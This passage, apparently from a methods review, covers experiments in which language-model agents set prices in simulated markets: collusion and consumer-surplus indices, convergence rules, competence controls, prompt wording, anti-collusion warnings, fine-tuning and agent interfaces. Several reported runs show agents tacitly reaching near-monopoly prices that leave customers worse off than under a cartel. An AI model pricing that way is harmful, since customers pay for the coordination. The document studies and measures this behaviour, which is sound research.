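By these counts, no GPT run was close to competitive. Anyone reusing the scheme should apply the two price rules first, because the categories otherwise overlap. For example, four firms that all charge 2.36 are over-priced under the fourth rule, but their profit index of about 0.71 also meets the first. The 0.3 margin is in the market's currency, so it has to grow with the currency scale α. "Near-Nash" is a loose label, because it covers any unprofitable run with an average price between 0.95 and 2.35, including one where a single seller charges far too much and the rest far too little.

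Another remedy is to measure the customers' side directly. Consumer surplus is the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Under logit demand, the average per potential customer is

CS = μ ln[exp(a_0/μ) + exp((a_1 − p_1)/μ) + … + exp((a_n − p_n)/μ)]

up to a constant. With a_0 = 0, this is the gain compared with having nothing to buy. In the four-firm market it is 1.02 at the Nash price and 0.36 at the monopoly price. The consumer-surplus index is (CS − CS at monopoly) / (CS at Nash − CS at monopoly), so it runs the opposite way from the other indices, with 1 for competition and 0 for monopoly.

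This index is −0.52 if all four firms charge 3.00 and 1.57 if they all charge 0.95, so it separates the two cases that look alike on the profit index. The Gemini market averaged −0.19 and the GPT market −0.11, so customers in both were worse off on average than under a cartel. The GPT average includes two runs with prices below cost, which were very good for customers and offset part of the harm in the other runs.

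Adding the firms' profits to consumer surplus gives total surplus, which shows whether high prices transferred value from customers to firms or destroyed it. On the same 0-to-1 scale, total surplus in the GPT market was −3.42. Customers lost a great deal, and those losses did not become profit for the firms.

### Which periods to count

Early prices mostly reflect the agents' opening guesses, so studies average over an outcome window at the end of the run. Fish and colleagues use periods 251 to 300. The runs in *Who Leads and Who Collects* last 200 periods and use periods 151 to 200, because a 300-period pilot gave essentially the same results in that window as in periods 251 to 300. Doubling the window to 100 periods changed no market's average profit index by more than 0.13. A change of that size matters little for a market at 0.8, but in the market with one seller from each of four models,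 it raised the index from 0.02 to 0.15. If prices cycle, the window should cover several full cycles, or the result will depend on where in a cycle the run ends.

Many studies also report whether prices converged, but they define convergence differently. Two of the definitions test whether prices have stopped moving. Fish and colleagues count a single-seller run as converged if the 10th and 90th percentiles of the price in periods 201 to 300 both lie within 5 percent of one value. *Who Leads and Who Collects* counts a run as converged if firms moved their prices by more than half a cent in no more than five of the final 50 periods.

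Keppo and colleagues say that their rule is consistent with the one used by Fish and colleagues, but it measures how close the sellers' prices are to each other. In each of 100 consecutive periods, no two prices may differ by more than 5 percent of the lowest. Two firms whose prices move together between 1.50 and 1.90 without settling would pass, while two that hold constant prices of 1.60 and 1.70 would fail. The GPT sellers described above did not converge in any of 20 runs under the half-cent rule, but they might well have passed this one because they planned to keep their prices near one another.

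Studies of reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, use other methods. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) requires the standard deviation of the firms' mean price to fall below 0.01 and stay there until the run ends. This rule can miss price changes when firms' prices move in opposite directions. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) runs every simulation for a fixed time and studies the last 5,000 periods, whether or not the programs have settled.

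A fixed length is the safer choice for language models too. Keppo and colleagues end a run as soon as it meets their rule, which saves a lot of computing when a full run takes two to three days. But prices that have been stable for 100 periods can still change. The script behind *Who Leads and Who Collects* had an early-stopping option, and the pilot showed that it would have cut off late price shifts more often for some models than for others, which would have biased comparisons between them.

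Early stopping also requires choosing which price to report for runs that never meet the rule. Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in period 1,000 for these runs and an average price for the rest. If two firms in an unconverged run end at 1.50 and 1.70, the reported price is 1.50 instead of the average of 1.60, and the elevation drops from 9 percent to 2 percent. Part of the difference between their converged and unconverged markets may therefore come from using two different price measures.

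### How many runs, and how to average them

Counting periods as separate observations makes results look far more certain than they are. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calculates the profit index for three separate 50-period stretches of each run and measures what share of the total variation lies between runs rather than within them. This share, the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 across markets, so a second stretch of the same run adds little new information.

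For the GPT market, the 95 percent interval based on 20 runs goes from −0.45 to 0.17. Treating the 1,000 periods in those windows as independent would shrink it to roughly −0.19 to −0.11. The two firms in a run are not independent either, so Fish and colleagues use only one firm from each run when they test for price differences.

The interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws 20 runs at random from the 20 observed, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. This is done 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the means form the interval. The method doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, which helps when runs fall into separate clusters, but it can only reuse outcomes that occurred. If one run in ten ends in a price war, a sample of seven runs will contain no price wars 48 percent of the time, and a sample of 20 will contain none 12 percent of the time. A valid interval also can't correct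 a misleading index, so the fact that the GPT interval includes zero doesn't show that those markets were competitive.

Small samples have been misleading in practice. The first ten Gemini runs had an average profit index of 0.84, and the next ten, collected a day later with identical settings, averaged 0.61. With one set of instructions, Garra found prices above p^N in all seven runs at α = 1, but in only 76 percent of the 21 runs across all three currency scales.

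When outcomes cluster, the mean can fall at a value that no run produced. The GPT mean of −0.15 lies between the over-priced runs and the near-monopoly ones, and the median of −0.34 is closer to what usually happened. But the median doesn't reflect how bad the unusual runs are, and it can jump from one cluster to another if the outcome of a single run changes. The mean is still the right figure for the expected harm to customers. It is best to give both and plot every run.

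Clustering also affects comparisons between treatments. Fish and colleagues and Garra both use Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spread. A permutation test, which relies less on the shape of the distribution, shuffles the runs between the two treatments thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. A study that makes many such comparisons should correct for their number, since some will look significant by luck.

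### What a study should report

At a minimum, readers need:

- p^N, p^M and the profit per firm at each, for the number of sellers actually in the market
- the mean and median across runs of both price and profit per firm, with the profit index calculated from realized profits and not from the average price
- the price index alongside the profit index, each with an interval based on runs
- each firm's own average price and profit
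- the number of runs in each outcome category, with prices above monopoly and below cost listed separately
- the number of runs, their length, the outcome window, any stopping rule, and the share of runs that converged under a stated definition
- a plot or data file with one point per run

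## Checking that the agents can price competently

Two agents can reach a price index of 0.7 without colluding if neither can tell which of its past prices earned the most. A low index is also ambiguous, because an agent that always adds 30 percent to a $1 cost would charge $1.30 with or without a competitor, and two such agents would appear to be competing hard. Researchers therefore start with control tests. In the simplest, the agent is the only seller in the market.

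### The monopoly test

The monopoly test keeps the main experiment's prompt, notes and price history but removes the competitor. In the logit formula, this is the same as giving the competitor an infinite price, which makes its weight zero. The best price is then about $1.80, and the agent has to find it from its own sales and profits.

Fish and colleagues gave this test to five models in December 2023 and January 2024, with three runs of 300 periods each. An agent passed a run if its price settled, under the convergence rule described earlier, within 5 percent of the best price (about $1.71 to $1.89). A seller at either end of that range still earns 98 percent of the maximum profit.

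| Model | Valid output | Stable price | Stable at the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Instant | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These models are long obsolete, and the result is now mostly of historical interest, because it explains why the first duopoly experiments used GPT-4. Claude Instant's row still shows why checking only for convergence is not enough. The model settled on a steady price in every run, but the price was wrong each time.

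The test applies to the whole agent, including its notes, and not only to the underlying model. Fish and colleagues showed this by running GPT-4 alone another 48 times while erasing different parts of its notes between periods. With both files intact, 12 of 12 runs reached the monopoly price. The count was also 12 of 12 without the insights file and 11 of 12 without the plans file, but only 6 of 12 with both erased. The agent still saw 100 periods of market data and still had to write out its plans and insights each time, so it had the same room to reason. It just couldn't read what it had written before. A researcher who changes the memory format should therefore repeat the monopoly test. (Memory also affects prices between competitors, which is a separate matter taken up later.)

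Three runs are weak evidence that an agent can price competently. An agent that succeeds half the time, as GPT-4 did without its notes, would pass all three one time in eight.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, repeated the test on seven later models. Five passed all three runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed none. The researchers also had each model compete against a copy of itself and calculated the price index, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. GPT-5 scored 0.04. Because it had found the best price every time it was alone, its near-competitive prices probably don't come from an inability to price. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.29 is much harder to interpret, because it could reflect either mild collusion or a failure to work out what to charge.

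An agent that fails the test may still price well. In another task in *EconEvals*, a lone seller faces demand that shifts from period to period, either steadily or in a wave. With one product to price, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 87.5 percent of the maximum profit over the last 50 periods, almost the same as GPT-5's 88.6 percent. Their test results may differ because Gemini kept trying new prices after it had found a good one, which helps when demand is shifting but breaks the 5 percent rule. Reporting the share of maximum profit alongside the pass rate would show whether a failed run lost much profit or only kept changing prices.

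The shifting-demand task is also closer to a duopoly, where an agent's demand shifts whenever its competitor changes price. Gemini 3 Pro Preview earned 96.8 percent of the maximum and closely anticipated the shifts in 10 of 12 markets. GPT-5 adapted far less well, despite its perfect record when demand was constant.

### Tests with the demand formula revealed

An agent that fails the monopoly test may be bad at experimenting or at working out a profit-maximizing price from what it knows. Giving it the demand formula separates these problems, because it then doesn't need to experiment. Keppo and colleagues did this with their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

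The test gave the model two one-period problems, 50 times each. In the first, a single seller chose prices for two products to maximize their joint profit, so the correct price was p^M. In the second, two sellers each maximized their own profit, so the correct price was p^N. The parameters were deliberately unfamiliar (a = 4, μ = 0.1, c = 3 and a_0 = 1) so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating prices from published studies. The model followed the output format every time. Its prices were within 5 percent of the correct ones in 48 of 50 runs for each of the monopolist's products, and in 46 and 42 runs for the two competing sellers.

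These results are weaker evidence of competence than they seem. With these parameters, the markup equations give a competitive price of about 3.12 and a joint-monopoly price of about 3.15, so a 5 percent margin around either one includes the other. It also includes the unit cost of 3.00, at which a seller earns nothing. A model that confused the competitive price with the monopoly price would have passed, and so would one that always sold at cost. But the eight failures by one of the competing sellers were serious errors, because a price had to be below 2.97 or above 3.28 to count as wrong.

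A better version of the check would use unfamiliar numbers that keep the competitive and monopoly prices distinct. For example, multiplying every parameter of the standard market by 3.7 leaves the monopoly price 31 percent above the competitive price. Scoring the answers by profit would also identify a seller that prices at cost.

Keppo and colleagues then hid the formula again and had the model price one product alone in the standard market for 300 periods. It began at $1.33 to $1.50, which earns roughly 56 to 80 percent of the maximum profit. After testing a few prices as high as $5.00, where almost nobody buys, it settled by period 224 at $1.82, about 1 percent above the best price. This shows that the agent can learn from feedback.

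The agent learned slowly, however. Under the stopping rule described earlier, runs with two patient agents lasted 195 periods on average, so many were shorter than the time this agent needed to find a good price alone. This would be a serious worry, but there is direct evidence of how the agents price against a competitor.

### Two agents told to ignore the future

That evidence comes from a control in which the prompt removes any reason to cooperate. Keppo and colleagues state each agent's discount factor in its prompt, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. A short-sighted agent gives no weight to later profit, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it from undercutting. Theory therefore predicts that two short-sighted firms will charge p^N.

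| Pair | Average price | Standard deviation across 10 runs | Average periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | 1.472 | 0.012 | 159 |
| Both patient | 1.801 | 0.027 | 195 |

The short-sighted pairs priced within a tenth of a cent of the competitive benchmark, 1.473, without being told the benchmark or the demand formula. The price gap between the two kinds of pair is about 12 times the larger standard deviation, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

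The result rules out several mundane explanations for the patient agents' high prices: an error in the simulator's demand, an error in the researchers' calculation of p^N, a prompt that pushed every agent towards high prices, or a model that couldn't learn from its sales. In any of these cases, the short-sighted agents would have had no reason to settle at the calculated p^N. This market and prompt produce competition when the agents have a reason to compete.

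The control doesn't show why patient agents charge more. They may expect a competitor to retaliate against a price cut. But a prompt that stresses future profit may also lead a model to write about stability and sustainable margins, and to choose higher prices accordingly, without any expectation about the competitor. Researchers could help separate these explanations by repeating the monopoly test with discount factors of 0 and 0.95, because a lone seller's best price in this market doesn't depend on its patience. If the patient seller still charged more, the instruction would be raising prices for reasons unrelated to rivals. Keppo and colleagues tested their lone seller only with a discount factor of 0.95.

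Telling an agent to prefer sooner profit does not give it a discount factor of zero. Fish and colleagues told pairs of GPT-4 agents that sooner profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, against 1.689 with similar instructions that lacked this sentence. GPT-4 may still have followed the instruction, because a firm that values next period's dollar at 90 cents also prefers sooner profit but is patient enough to sustain the monopoly price.

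**Controls without language models.** Researchers can check the market by running simpler pricing programs in it. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, including each against itself, in their market with identical goods. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 markets were in the competitive range. High prices among language models in that market are therefore hard to attribute to the market's rules.

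The most striking exception was UCB, an algorithm that picks the price with the best profit record after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB programs stayed near the price ceiling, with a price index of 0.93, which is almost perfect collusion by that measure. Yet each could have gained a great deal by undercutting the other. Their potential one-period gains added up to 217, in a market where total profit can't exceed 260. UCB tracks only its own profits and doesn't see the competitor's price, so it can't threaten to punish a price cut. A plausible explanation for the high prices is that two copies of the same program try the same prices at the same time, so neither finds out what it would earn by undercutting alone.

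### Passing alone and mispricing against rivals

Fish and colleagues treat good pricing in a monopoly as a necessary condition for using a model in a market with several firms, but it is not a sufficient one. An agent that ignores its competitor and always charges $1.80 would pass the monopoly test perfectly. Two of these agents in the standard duopoly would have a price index of 0.72 and a profit index of about 0.9, although neither is cooperating with the other.

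The example is close to real results. The patient pairs' average price of $1.801 is almost exactly the lone seller's best price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues show in detail, one of the two agents opened at $1.80, explored only prices between there and $2.00, and finished at $1.796. The match may well be a coincidence. The agents mentioned the opponent's price and the danger of a price war in their written reasons, which suggests that they were not simply ignoring the competition. Still, neither the monopoly test nor the short-sighted control rules out that the instructions to be patient made them price as if they were alone.

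Pairing an agent with a fixed-price competitor would directly test whether it can price competently. The competitor never retaliates, so once an agent has seen enough of the price history to recognize this, even a patient agent has no reason to charge anything but the most profitable price for the current period. If the competitor always charges $1.80, that price is about $1.61, which earns $36.4 a period instead of the $32.7 from matching $1.80. An agent that stays at $1.80 for 300 periods has failed either to find the better price or to recognize that the competitor won't retaliate.

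Models can also price too low against rivals, as GPT-5-mini did. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their short-sighted control with this model, the average price over five runs was $1.046, barely above cost. Each firm would earn about $2.30 a period at that price, roughly a tenth of the competitive profit. Either firm could have made three and a half times as much immediately by raising its own price to about $1.33, and immediate profit was its only goal under the prompt. Perhaps the model was applying the textbook result for identical products.

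The patient GPT-5-mini pairs, as reported earlier, went well above the monopoly price. Keppo and colleagues read these results as support for their main findings because patience again raised prices. The direction does agree. But the short-sighted pairs missed the competitive price by 43 cents, so for this model the control failed, and the distance between the two pairs is a poor measure of collusion. (Pairs that mix a patient agent with a short-sighted one raise further questions, which belong with the other mixed markets.)

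### Signs of failure

Many problems are visible in the logs before anyone calculates an index.

| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Two Claude 2.1 monopoly runs stopped, in periods 2 and 6, after ten failed attempts in a row | The remaining runs may not be typical |
| Malformed output | Llama 2 completed no valid run, and GPT-3.5 needed retries for 9 percent of queries, against 0.3 percent for GPT-4 | If the simulator fills gaps with the previous price, the price looks stable |
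| Price stuck at its opening value | Some Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite markets stayed at 3.00 | An untested first guess looks like an agreement |
| Steady but unprofitable price | Claude Instant when alone | The run passes a convergence check |
| Drift without profit reasoning | GPT-5-nano sellers followed one another above the monopoly price | Imitation looks like coordination |

It is best to decide how to treat such runs before the main experiment begins, because dropping them afterwards can bias the result, particularly if they are refusals. One of Claude 2.1's refusals mentioned the risk of manipulating prices and taking advantage of consumers. A model that refuses for that reason might do so more often when its prices are high, and deleting those runs would make it look more competitive than it is.

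## How prompt wording changes the result

Even a competent pricing agent may charge a very different price when two or three sentences of its instructions change. In their main duopoly experiment, Fish and colleagues used two versions of the prompt prefix, the opening instructions that state the agent's goal, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

Both versions make long-run profit the top priority and ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in what follows:

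- P1 repeats the profit goal and warns against actions that "undermine profitability".
- P2 suggests trying "possibly risky or aggressive options" to gather data, and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also asks the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

The agents used GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each prefix had 21 runs, seven at each currency scale. Both firms in a run used the same prefix.

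Prices and profits were above the Bertrand–Nash level with both prefixes, but P1 prices were much higher, and some exceeded the monopoly price. If wording had no effect, a price difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. P1 profits were close to the monopoly level. The P2 runs are the GPT-4 runs mentioned earlier, with a price index of 0.48 and a profit index of 0.55. Someone who saw only the P1 runs would therefore report nearly complete collusion, even though the same model's P2 results were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks.

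The evidence for a difference in profit was weaker (p < 0.05), probably because joint profit changes little near the monopoly price and the P1 agents that priced above it lost some of their gains. Price is therefore a more sensitive measure than profit for comparing prompts in this range.

P1 again produced higher prices when Fish and colleagues made demand random. They ran each prefix another 21 times, with an added sentence warning that market conditions keep changing. When one firm's product was better than the other's, both firms' prices were higher under P1, but with only 12 runs per prefix the evidence was weak (p < 0.10).

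This design shows that wording matters, but not which words are responsible. P1 has a warning that P2 lacks, and P2 has three elements that P1 lacks, so any of the four could explain the difference. The competence checks also leave a gap, because they tested GPT-4 as a monopolist with only the shared opening text, not with P1 or P2. If P1 makes a lone seller charge more than $1.80, part of its effect on the duopoly has nothing to do with the competitor. A few monopoly runs with each prefix would show whether it does.

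### Knowledge and emphasis

One simple explanation is that P2 gives the agent a useful fact, that lower prices sell more. In earlier work, telling Q-learning programs this had changed the outcome substantially. Fish and colleagues therefore asked new agents, with no price history or notes, whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. The agents answered yes all 20 times with each prefix.

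Ignorance of this basic fact therefore doesn't explain why the P1 agents charged more. But the test doesn't show how much each agent expects to gain from a price cut, which matters more for choosing a price than the direction of the effect. It also doesn't show whether the agents consider the fact when nobody asks. Only P2 agents read the reminder, and they read it before each of their 300 decisions, so emphasis is still a plausible explanation. It also fits the agents' notes, where P2 agents wrote more about undercutting and P1 agents wrote more about maintaining prices.

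### Asking for earlier profit

If agents keep prices high for the sake of future profit, telling them to give future profit less weight should lower prices. Fish and colleagues tested this with a third prefix, P3, in the 12 runs mentioned earlier. P3 keeps P2's advice on exploration and undercutting, but replaces the goal of long-run profit with a goal to maximize profit over many periods while always preferring profit that comes sooner.

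| | P2, 21 runs | P3, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1.689 | 1.685 |
| Median price | 1.663 | 1.680 |
| Average profit per firm | 28.617 | 28.252 |
| Median profit per firm | 28.360 | 28.936 |
| Price index | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Profit index | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The averages fell slightly and the medians rose slightly, so there is no sign of the expected drop. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more. P3 agents did write about price wars more often than P2 agents.

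This result is compatible with Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted control, because even a patient firm prefers to earn profit sooner. The two experiments also used different models. Testing whether the stated discount factor or the model made the difference would require giving the same model both instructions.

### Two prefixes in one market

Competing firms are unlikely to write identical instructions, so Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets in which one firm's agent used prompt P1 and the other's used P2. Both firms still set higher prices and earned higher profits than in the Bertrand–Nash outcome. The P1 agent charged more than the P2 agent, but less than P1 agents charged when they faced each other. The P2 agent earned more because its lower price was closer to the one that would maximize its single-period profit given its rival's price.

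The comparison shows that high prices don't depend on both firms using the same wording, but it doesn't show whether a firm should choose P2. That depends on whether P2 earns more against a P1 competitor than P1 would earn against the same competitor. Two P1 agents together earn close to monopoly profit, so a firm that switches from P1 to P2 could earn more than its rival and still earn less than before.

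### The auction experiment

The clearest comparison of wording comes from the first-price auction introduced earlier, in which two GPT-4 bidders both value the item at v. The two sets of instructions differ only in one reminder, which in A1 is that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the agent wins, and in A2 is that higher bids are more likely to win. Both reminders are true, and obvious to anyone who understands the auction.

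Fish and colleagues ran 12 auctions of 300 periods with each version of the prompt, A1 and A2. The bidders earned an average of 0.115v each with A1 and 0.006v with A2. The two bidders' combined profit equals v minus the winning bid, so the average winning bid was 0.77v with A1 and about 0.99v with A2. Since full collusion would give each bidder about 0.5v, the profit index was 0.23 with A1 and 0.01 with A2.

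The A2 result can't be distinguished from competition, because even two bidders who both stop one cent below v earn 0.005v each when v is 1. In this market, whether the bidders appeared to collude depended on a single true sentence in the prompt.

### The same prefixes with other models

Later studies gave P1 and P2 to other models. Garra ran each prefix 21 times with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model. P1 again led to higher prices and profits, but the whole range was lower than with GPT-4. With P1, 16 of the 21 runs ended above the Bertrand–Nash price and only one above the monopoly price. With P2, only six ended above the Bertrand–Nash price, and the average was below it. Whether DeepSeek-V3.1's prices looked collusive therefore depended on the prefix, whereas GPT-4's looked collusive to some degree with both.

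With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, Lu and colleagues found a wider gap in price index between P1 and P2 than the P2 result for GPT-4 would suggest. The average price was 1.838 with P1 (a price index of 0.81) and 1.528 with P2 (0.12). These averages are rough because they come from three runs per prefix and the last 20 periods of each. The paper calls P1 the "Collusive" prompt and P2 the "Competitive" one, which is misleading because P1 doesn't mention collusion or a competitor, and P2 produced prices well above the competitive level with GPT-4. Naming prompts after their content is better than naming them after the result they are expected to produce.

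### Telling agents not to collude

A direct instruction might move prices even further than an incidental reminder. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and ran each version of the experiment five times. Garra instead added a warning to both P1 and P2 and ran each combination seven times. The warning begins "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and says that sustained high prices may bring penalties.

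| Agents | Average price without the added text | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, both patient | 2.312 | 1.044 |
| GPT-5-mini, both short-sighted | 1.046 | 1.033 |
| GPT-5-mini, one patient and one short-sighted | 1.999 | 1.052 |
| GPT-5-mini, only one sees its rival's past prices | 2.087 | 1.444 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with P1 | 1.730 | 1.582 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with P2 | 1.398 | 1.453 |

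The instruction to GPT-5-mini had a large effect, but in three of the four cases it did not produce competitive pricing. At 1.044, the patient pairs charged so little that either firm could have earned far more by raising its price alone, the same mistake the short-sighted pairs made earlier. The agents may have taken any profitable margin as a sign of collusion. Customers would gain from the low prices, but a firm that noticed would probably delete the instruction. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have little reason to include it at all, and that regulators may be unable to verify that they have.

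Garra's warning had a milder effect. With P1 it cut the price index from 0.57 to 0.24, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Bertrand–Nash price. With P2 it raised the average price by about five cents, and four runs ended above the Bertrand–Nash price instead of two. With only seven runs, this increase could easily be chance. Alternatively, the warning about high prices may have given the agents a rough reference point for a normal price, moving their prices towards it from above and below.

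Garra notes that the difference between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant once agents had the warning. But the gap was still 13 cents, and seven runs per prefix are too few to show that it had disappeared. The way to measure the warning's effect is to compare P1 runs with and without it.

Garra also tried changing the agents' profits instead of their instructions. When average prices stayed well above the Bertrand–Nash level, it deducted a penalty from the profit each agent saw, and the penalty grew with that firm's accumulated overcharges. Two firms that held the monopoly price would keep about $17 each per period, less than they would earn by competing. The agents received no explanation, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. With P1, the price index fell to 0.08, so the hidden penalty lowered prices more than the open warning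 did. Adding a third seller that set random prices near the original competitive level pushed prices even lower, below the Bertrand–Nash price recalculated for that market.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from a written prohibition. It used the Cournot market of Lin and colleagues, where two firms can collude by dividing the products between them. It tested six pairings, three of a model with itself and three of different models. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs across the six pairings.

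In one condition, the agents had no rules about collusion. In a second, their prompts included a fixed set of written rules against it, which the researchers call a constitution, but this did not reliably reduce collusion. In the third, the researchers published a list of violations and penalties, and software checked each market's results against the list and applied the penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs with no rules and 5.6 percent of runs in the third condition, and the average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

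Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a prohibition doesn't bind agents that have an incentive to break it. That conclusion is too general, given GPT-5-mini's results. The studies differ in their models, their wording and the form that collusion takes. An agent told not to collude on price can comply by charging less. Market division is harder for an agent to recognize in its own behavior, because a firm that makes more of its cheaper product and less of its expensive one may just be cutting costs. The enforcement condition also changed both what the agents knew about the rules and what they earned, so the improvement can't be attributed to penalties alone.

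### Fine-tuning the model

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o. They calculated the best choices for two kinds of player in simple economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and trained one version on each player's choices. The "rational" player counts only its own payoff. The "moral" player gives half the weight to its own payoff and half to what it would receive if everyone acted as it does. They then paired copies of the same version in the standard pricing duopoly.

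| Agents | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 | 0.310 |
| Rational version | 1.726 | 1.475 | 0.252 |
| Moral version | 1.639 | 1.436 | 0.203 |

Both kinds of training lowered prices with both prefixes and made the choice of prefix matter less, but wording still mattered at least as much as training. Replacing the original model with the moral version lowered the price by 20 cents with P1 and by 9 cents with P2. Replacing P1 with P2 lowered the price by 20 cents for the moral version and by more for the others. These results come from only three runs per cell. Lu and colleagues count 60 observations per cell, but these are 20 successive periods from each run.

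The moral version's prices are also lower than theory predicts if its preference for actions that everyone could take considers only the two sellers. Each seller would then consider the profit it would earn if both charged its price, which is highest at the monopoly price. Giving that hypothetical profit half the weight leads to an equilibrium price of about 1.71, well above the competitive 1.47. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's pricing below the Bertrand–Nash level as consistent with such a preference. Training on the moral player's answers may have taught the model something broader, such as fairness that extends to customers. Developers can't assume that a preference trained in simple games will have its textbook effect on prices.

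### Testing a family of prompts

Researchers who use only one prompt can't tell how much of their result comes from its wording. They can find out by writing a set of prompts before the main runs, using all of them, and reporting every result. Fixing the set in advance matters because a researcher who tries several wordings and publishes only the most striking result will overstate the effect, even unintentionally.

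The prompt family should include both paraphrases and variants that add or remove content, such as the reminder about undercutting or a ban on collusion. Paraphrases change only the wording, so they show how sensitive the agents are to details that a firm would consider irrelevant. The comparisons above all change the content or emphasis of the instructions, and therefore provide little evidence about the effects of paraphrasing alone.

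Finding out which phrases matter need not take many more runs. P1 and P2 differ in four elements: the warning about profitability, the advice to take risks, the reminder about undercutting, and the condition for settling on a strategy. Including or omitting each one gives 16 prompts. Three runs of each make 48, compared with the 42 that Fish and colleagues used for P1 and P2, and give 24 runs with each phrase and 24 without. Testing a single phrase takes only two prompts. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, gave such a pair to nine models: one prompt asks for maximum long-run cumulative profit, and the other adds that lowering the price may increase sales volume. Researchers should also run each prompt through the monopoly test, so that they don't mistake wording that makes a lone seller misprice for wording that encourages collusion.

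The analysis should separate differences between prompts from differences between runs of the same prompt. With R runs per prompt, an estimate of the variance between prompts is

variance of the prompt averages − (average variance between runs of the same prompt) / R.

The subtraction is necessary because prompt averages would differ somewhat by chance even if wording had no effect. As a rough example, prices in Garra's runs without a warning averaged 1.730 with P1 and 1.398 with P2. The reported p-value of 0.0105 implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.20 between runs with the same prefix, and the formula then gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 between prompts. Wording therefore affected prices about as much as random variation between runs did, although two deliberately different prompts are a poor sample of everything a firm might write.

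This affects how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose those two figures held for a wide range of plausible prompts, and a researcher could afford 42 runs to estimate the average price across that range:

| Design | Standard error of the average price |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 42 runs | 0.22 |
| 2 prompts, 21 runs each | 0.16 |
| 14 prompts, 3 runs each | 0.07 |

With a single prompt, the usual calculation would give a standard error of only 0.03, because it leaves out how much the average varies between prompts. That figure is far too small if the result is meant to apply to prompts in general, though it is correct for the prompt tested. More runs of that prompt would shrink it further without accounting for the variation between prompts.

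Published results should include the average for each prompt and the lowest and highest of these averages. They should also include the number of prompts, because the range tends to widen as prompts are added. An overall average is useful only if the prompts tested resemble what firms would write. For a regulator, the highest average may matter more, because firms can choose their own wording and have a reason to keep the wording that earns the most.

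A result from one prompt can show that a behavior is possible. The P1 runs show that GPT-4 agents can reach near-monopoly profits in this market without any instruction to collude, and results from other prompts cannot change that. But a low score under one prompt does not show that a model will score low under another, as DeepSeek-V3.1's results with P1 and P2 illustrate. One prompt is also a weak basis for ranking models, and ranking them under different prompts is worse. The GPT-5.2 runs described earlier used P1, so they should be compared with GPT-4's P1 runs, not its P2 runs, which had lower prices.

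## How market design and the agent's interface change the result

The same model with the same instructions can price near the monopoly level in one experiment and near the competitive level in another. Bichler and colleagues gave copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash the P1 prefix and had them compete in their market for identical goods, where a unit costs 0.10 and customers pay at most 0.36. The average market price was 0.322 in one set-up and 0.113 in the other. The set-ups differed only in the agents' interface, which determined what each agent saw, what form its answer took, and how often it made a decision.

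Market rules are separate from the agent's interface and include how similar the products are, how demand behaves, whether firms choose prices or quantities, and whether they can exchange messages. Changing these rules usually changes the benchmarks, so researchers need to recalculate them before comparing scores. Changing the interface doesn't change the benchmarks (unless it limits agents to a menu of prices), so any difference in the score comes from the agents' behavior.

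### One market, two interfaces

Bichler and colleagues label each interface with a short code. P means the agent names a single ("point") price, and D means it gives a probability distribution over a menu of 21 prices. R means it reads the raw history, period by period, and S means it reads a summary. The number in the code is how many periods pass between decisions.

With P-R-1, which is essentially the interface of Fish and colleagues, the agent sets a new price every period and sees its rival's past prices. With D-S-50, the agent decides only once every 50 periods. It reads a table with one row for each price it has recently charged, showing how often it used that price and what it sold and earned on average. It then assigns a probability to each price on the menu, and software draws the next 50 prices from those probabilities. It never sees the rival's prices. A firm might choose this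 interface simply because it needs far fewer model calls.

The 0.322 comes from five P-R-1 runs of 300 periods, and the 0.113 from ten D-S-50 runs of 2,000 periods. Customers kept 15 percent of the available surplus in the P-R-1 markets and 95 percent in the D-S-50 markets. A third interface, D-S-25, which has a more neutral prompt and a decision every 25 periods, also ended at 0.113.

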